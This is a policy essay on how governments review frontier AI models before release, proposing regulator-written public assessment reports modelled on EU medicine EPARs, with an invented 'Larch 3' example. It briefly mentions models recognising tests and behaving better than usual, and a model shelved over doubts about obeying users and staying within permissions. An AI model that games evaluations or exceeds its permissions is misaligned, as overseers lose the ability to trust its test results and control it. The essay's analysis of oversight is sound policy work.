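Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. It also directs them to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order states that these provisions do not authorise mandatory licensing.

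Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that on 26 June OpenAI restricted the release of a new model at the administration's request. Hours later, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model. OpenAI received approval for a broad launch of GPT-5.6 in July.

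The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law. The group is a persistent critic of the administration, but it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its description of events is hard to dispute. Two leading developers waited for official approval before a wider release, and no public assessment explains why approval came when it did.

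The public can't read the White House's framework for reviewing frontier models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that the finished framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. Various officials carry out the review instead of a single agency. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) added that officials had told companies they would not release the framework, though they planned a public event to promote it. By September, according to a second Axios *Scoop* (2026), even the companies that had seen the text were essentially working from memory. The framework had no process for telling the public about incidents that a model causes before its release.

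A non-profit ethics group has sued over the government's failure to hand over information about the reviews, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know about it, including which models it covers.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A detailed public test of hacking ability could help attackers, or let developers train their models to get the right score. That is a reason to withhold the test questions and perhaps some results, but not who makes the decision or what standard a model has to meet.

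China does have a formal approval process. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to carry out a security assessment and register many of their services with the authorities. The internet regulator publishes lists of registered services, but the lists don't include the reasons each one passed.

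## What a regulator-written report on a frontier model would require

Many people have proposed requiring AI developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model, as drug companies must for a medicine. They have written much more about what the developer should have to prove than about whether the regulator should publish its reasons.

### Proposals that draw on drug regulation

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, interviewed 20 experts for its early and detailed proposal, *Safe before sale* (2023). The paper recommended requiring approval just before a developer makes a foundation model (a general-purpose model that other companies build on) widely available. The developer would have to prove that the model was safe. Existing regulators would then separately approve its use in high-risk areas such as healthcare.

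The institute noted that the FDA can demand trial data, patient data and sometimes internal emails, but "releases only a summary of safety and efficacy" after approval. This is more accurate for medical devices, the institute's main example, than for drugs, for which the FDA publishes its reviewers' documents. The institute's 16 recommendations would make developers document and disclose far more, but none would make the regulator publish its own assessment.

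The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) comes closer to the idea behind an EPAR. The American research group admired how the FDA produces information, though it took no position on whether AI needs a new agency. Since 2007, US law has required the FDA to share the analysis behind its approvals of new drugs. The FDA also reformats companies' documents for the public and adds its own analysis, which sometimes contradicts theirs. AI Now thought an AI regulator might need rules to stop its leaders from using secrecy to avoid criticism. It left open how much of the developers' own information to publish alongside the assessment, because start-ups may worry about helping larger competitors.

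*Certified Safe* (2024) bases its proposal mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A developer would need permission to train any model above a certain amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements, and the developer would plan experiments to meet each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would issue a "deployment card" with the legal conditions of release and the safety measures required afterwards. The card resembles a medicine's product information, which sets out how doctors may use it, but an EPAR also includes the regulator's reasons for allowing that use.

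Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell were more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They thought drug-style approval, applied simply, would fit frontier models poorly, partly because the product is hard to define and the possible harms are very uncertain.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that US Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government stop the release of certain models and let companies challenge the decision in court. In mid-September 2026 the negotiators still disagreed over who should run the safety tests and had not published a text.

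Two days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports and other groups sent Senate leaders a letter (ARI, 2026). In it, they asked for binding standards set by the government and for "substantive, transparent, and independent evaluations", but didn't explain what "transparent" would involve.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, also wants an FDA-style system, according to *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, October 2026). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposed US law dated 4 December 2026, would require independent safety tests before anyone uses or deploys the systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones.

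These proposals are based on the FDA or other American regulators, not EMA, so applying the evidence on EPARs to AI is an inference. No regulator has tried this.

### What would have to exist first

An EPAR depends on several arrangements that people in the medicines world take for granted. Only some of them exist for AI.

| What an EPAR depends on | EU medicines | Frontier models in December 2026 |
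|---|---|---|
| A decision to explain | The Commission grants or refuses every authorisation | The EU and UK make no decision before release. US officials have approved some releases without giving public reasons |
| A legal duty to submit evidence | The company submits a full dossier | Partial: developers send model reports to the EU's AI Office, and California requires a public report |
| Staff who can assess the evidence | EMA and the national agencies | Some, mainly in the AI Office and the UK and US testing institutes |
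| A fixed template | EMA sets the headings | None for an official assessment, though the EU code lists what developers must cover |
| A rule on deletions | EMA removes commercially confidential information | California has a rule for developers' reports. No rule covers a regulator's report, because there isn't one |

The most important thing missing is a regulator's decision on whether a model can be released. The AI Now Institute argued that the FDA gets its power from controlling entry to the market, and that companies have the strongest reasons to comply before approval. Eisai had to answer the CHMP's questions because it couldn't sell Leqembi in the EU otherwise. An AI developer can usually release a model without answering awkward questions about it.

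Even without this power, a regulator such as the AI Office could usefully publish a short assessment of each model report it receives, including which questions the developer hadn't answered and why the Commission did or didn't act. It would first have to settle what it may disclose from confidential submissions. The assessment would be weaker than an EPAR, but the AI Office could publish it without waiting for a system of approvals.

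A power to block models wouldn't by itself require the government to publish its reasons. Under the Senate draft, the government would have to defend a refusal if the company went to court. But a company has no reason to challenge an approval, so the public would learn least about decisions that were too lenient. Congress would have to add a duty to explain approvals, like the one Article 13(3) creates for medicines.

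The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from July 2026, suggests that the industry and the administration may soon agree on a different kind of regulator, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises the American stockbrokers who fund it. A private regulator could write good reports, but FINRA isn't subject to the US freedom of information law, so outsiders seeking the documents behind a report would have even less to rely on than Prescrire had with EMA. Any law creating such a body would need to include the duty to publish from the start.

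### The developer's safety case and the regulator's answer

In the report, the regulator's assessors would respond to the developer's safety case claim by claim. They would state which claims they accepted, which they rejected, and what evidence led to each decision. They would also need to mark the claims they hadn't assessed, because readers may take silence for agreement.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is already in a suitable form. It claims that severe misalignment the company hasn't noticed is "very unlikely". Assessors might accept much of the evidence for this but object that models may recognise when they are being tested. They could then publish a finding of "unlikely" until Anthropic provided evidence that didn't depend on tests. Readers would know where the company and the assessors disagreed, and Anthropic would know what evidence was missing.

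Under this arrangement, the developer chooses the claims, so it can leave out any it can't support. *Certified Safe* avoids this problem by having the regulator write the requirements. A regulator could similarly publish a list of claims that every safety case must cover, such as one about how well the developer protects the model from theft. The report would then have an entry for each claim, even if the developer had submitted nothing on it.

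The assessors should also quote the developer's claim and write the finding in their own words, so readers can tell the two apart. The safety case could be a separate document, unlike Eisai's submission in the Leqembi report.

### Rules drawn from the faults of EPARs

Most of the documented faults of EPARs suggest a fairly simple rule for a new kind of report.

| Fault in EPARs | Rule for a report on an AI model |
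|---|---|
| Reports on similar medicines give different facts, and some omit any measure of uncertainty | Give the same items for every test |
| Readers can't tell whether a missing result was bad, or existed at all | List every test planned for the decision, including failed ones |
| Assessors may remove a doubt they no longer pursue, and a majority opinion may have no vote count | List open doubts, dissents and the vote |
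| The law says "immediately" but sets no number of days | Publish by a fixed date linked to the release |
| EMA doesn't have to test its lay summaries on readers | Test the summary before publication |
| EMA publishes assessments of only some later changes | Record every significant change and incident |
| Readers may not know that the regulator deleted something | Mark each deletion and give the reason |
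| Assessors may copy a company's figure without recalculating it | State who produced each result and who checked it |

The fixed items would differ from those for a drug trial. If a model completes 20 of 50 hacking tasks, its score is 40%, but with so few tasks the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 54%. The score also depends on how hard the testers tried. The report would need to give the number of attempts per task, the tools and time the model had, the exact version tested, and whether its safeguards were on.

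The list of failed tests should include both tests the model did badly on and tests that didn't work. It can't sensibly include every failed test, because a developer may run thousands of small tests while building a model. A workable rule would cover the tests that the developer and the regulator agree in advance will count, plus any other test whose result contradicts a claim in the safety case.

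If the regulator published the report on the day of release, businesses could read it before they adopt the model. When a developer plans to let anyone download a model, the report should come out earlier, perhaps by two weeks, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Outside researchers could then point out a serious mistake in time for the regulator to act on it.

The regulator should also publish a report when it refuses a model or the developer withdraws its application, as EMA does for medicines. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a Chinese news report from early October, OpenAI had shelved its newest model after tests raised concerns about whether it obeyed users and stayed within its permissions. Other developers could learn a lot from an official account of a model that wasn't ready.

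Tests of the summary should include people like those the AI system will affect, as well as likely buyers. The AI Now Institute pointed out that the organisation buying a system is often not the one affected by it. For example, an employer may choose a system that screens job applicants, who have no say in the choice. The tests could use the existing 90% targets in EU guidance for package leaflets.

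The FDA's treatment of medical software is a better guide to handling updates than an EPAR. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes how a developer can agree a plan with the FDA for certain later changes and then make them without a new approval. A new use still needs approval. A regulator could include such a plan in its report on an AI model and add a dated entry whenever the developer used it. Each version of the model would need its own identifier, so that readers could match an incident to the version the assessors had tested.

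### An invented example

Suppose a developer wants to release a model called Larch 3. The model and every figure below are invented. The report might have these parts:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Public summary | The decision, the main risks and what nobody yet knows, in two pages |
| Decision | Approved with conditions, by five votes to two, with the dates of each step |
| Model assessed | The version, its tools and safeguards, and who may use it |
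| List of tests | 41 tests agreed in advance: 36 completed, 3 abandoned with reasons, 2 still running |
| Claims | Each claim in the safety case, with the assessors' finding |
| Effects table | The few benefits and harms that decided the matter |
| Reasons | How the assessors weighed the effects, and why they chose the conditions |
| Doubts and dissent | Open questions, and the two dissenters' reasons |
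| Deletions | The place, type and reason for each |
| History | Later changes, incidents and reassessments |

One row of the effects table, also invented, could look like this:

| Effect | Measure | Larch 3 | Larch 2 (already on sale) | Internet search only | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with hacking (harm) | Novices who broke into a simulated company network within two days | 18 of 60 (30%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 6 of 60 (10%) | Regulator ran the test at random assignment, with safeguards on. Network simpler than a real one |

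The result depends heavily on which comparison a reader chooses. Larch 3 raised the success rate by 20 percentage points compared with internet search (95% confidence interval 6 to 34), which is unlikely to be due to chance, and by 10 points compared with Larch 2 (−5 to 25), which could easily be due to chance.

The table should always include a comparison with no AI model at all. The developer would prefer the comparison with Larch 2, but if each new model only has to be about as safe as the last, the risk can grow a lot over several generations without a large increase in any single report. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes a similar problem with medical devices that the FDA clears because they resemble older ones. Over several generations, the devices can drift from the use the FDA originally approved.

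In the part on claims, the assessors would quote the developer's statement that Larch 3 gives unskilled attackers "no meaningful help". They might mark it "not accepted" and set a condition that customers prove their identity before using the model for security work. The two dissenters might argue that attackers could easily get around an identity check. Someone who disagreed with the decision would know which test, condition and argument to criticise.

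A real table would have rows for benefits too, such as how many security flaws the model helped defenders to find and fix.

### Whether assessors would know what to measure

Before a drug trial starts, the company and the FDA agree on its end points, the measures used to judge whether the drug has worked. Frontier AI has few agreed measures of danger. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, says there is "no common measuring stick". It proposes that US agencies publish a scale of hazard levels within six months, with safeguards for each level, as they do for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

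According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), Anthropic's confidential draft bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. No test before release can measure such harm directly, so assessors would have to infer it from something they can measure, such as novices' success on a simulated network.

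Drug regulators call such stand-ins surrogate end points. Tumour shrinkage in the cancer drug trials is an example. A report on a frontier model would rest almost entirely on surrogates, and the assessors would have to explain why they trusted each one.

Agreed end points also leave some disputes unresolved. Everyone used the same scale for Leqembi, but the experts and the company still disagreed about whether a half-point difference mattered. Publishing the reasons for a decision is probably most useful when the measures are in dispute. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested that a regulator could start with light requirements for approval and strong ones for transparency, then tighten the approval requirements as standards develop. This seems sensible, although refusing approval without a settled standard would look arbitrary and might not survive in court.

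A harder problem is that people use one AI model to write software, discuss an illness and do homework, whereas EMA approves a medicine for particular groups of patients. AI Now concluded that FDA-style review works best for a specific application, and that foreseeing every harm from a general-purpose model may be impossible. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted approval for both the model and its applications, because a danger that appears in many uses is easiest to stop before the model spreads.

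The two views are compatible in a public report. The report could cover a few severe dangers that don't depend on the customer, such as help with weapons or loss of human control, and state that nobody had assessed the model as, say, a medical adviser. But then the assessors couldn't weigh all the model's benefits against all its risks, as the CHMP tries to do for a medicine. They could only judge whether certain risks were low enough.

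Frequent releases would strain any system built on EMA's 210-day timetable. Anthropic published three system cards in about ten weeks in autumn 2026. A regulator could write a full report for a new generation of models and a short supplement for a minor update, but it would need to watch for minor updates that add up to a major change.

It could also start early, since *Certified Safe* has the regulator and the developer agree on the tests during training. METR had finished its view of Claude Mythos 5.2 nearly seven weeks before the release, so there is evidently some time for outside work. But seven weeks is still short for questions, answers, a vote and a readable report, so some releases will probably have to wait if the public wants a proper assessment.

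A report tied to public release also misses models that a developer uses only internally. Some proposals would make companies evaluate these models before using them to build successors. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) considers this more practical than some other ideas. He is wary of new regulation and thinks an AI catastrophe is fairly unlikely, and he asks who would set the criteria and decide that a model was safe enough. A duty to publish wouldn't settle that question, but it would require whoever decides to make the criteria public.

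### Whether readers could rely on the result

The assessors would have to withhold test questions and any findings that could help attackers. They could still publish the type of test, who ran it, the conclusion, the standard the model had to meet, and whether anyone dissented.

In EMA's case, the reason for blacking out so much of the Comirnaty trial documents was legitimate, but it applied to most of the chapters on side effects. "National security" could justify deleting even more of a report on a frontier model. A second body, such as a court or a parliamentary committee, should therefore be able to read the full report and overrule deletions. The developer should be able to propose deletions but not decide on them.

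Finding enough qualified assessors would be difficult, because AI companies employ many of the people who understand frontier models and can pay them more than a government can. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted an AI regulator to have as much money as the regulators for medicines, aviation or nuclear power. In 2023 it said the UK's civil aviation regulator had more than 1,000 staff and its nuclear regulator around 700. Few companies can afford to build frontier models, so an AI regulator might manage with fewer people at first.

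Fees from developers could pay for much of this, as they do at EMA and the FDA. AI Now warned that the FDA must regularly submit its budgets to the companies that pay its fees, which gives them influence over it. Lawmakers could set the fees without giving developers a say in the regulator's budget. An AI regulator would have to use some experts with ties to the industry, and the report should name them and state their interests.

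Assessors would also depend on the developer's data, but they could check results more easily than EMA can. A regulator can't repeat an 18-month trial in 1,800 patients to check the result, but it can often repeat a software test in days if the developer gives it full access to the model. The regulator could choose a few of the developer's most important tests at random, rerun them and publish both sets of results.

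The regulator couldn't check everything by repeating tests. The developer would hold the training records, the reports of incidents inside the company and the results of tests it never mentioned. Inspectors would need the right to look for these, with penalties for hiding them, and the report should state whether an inspection took place, which EPARs don't have to do. Repeating a test also wouldn't help if the model recognised it and behaved better than usual.

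The hardest objection to answer is that an official report could make people feel safer than they should. Readers know that a system card comes from the company selling the model, and may discount it. They may trust a regulator's report much more, even if it is based on the same weak tests. Even the title *Certified Safe* implies more than a set of experiments can prove.

Careful writing would help somewhat. The summary could begin with what the assessors didn't test, and interviewers could ask trial readers whether they thought the model was now safe for every use. If many said yes, the writers would have to revise the report. Legislators could also keep developers liable for harm after approval, as drug companies are in the United States, so that a favourable report didn't serve as a legal defence. But some people will read only the word "approved", and a well-written report could do harm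 by making poor tests look better than they are.
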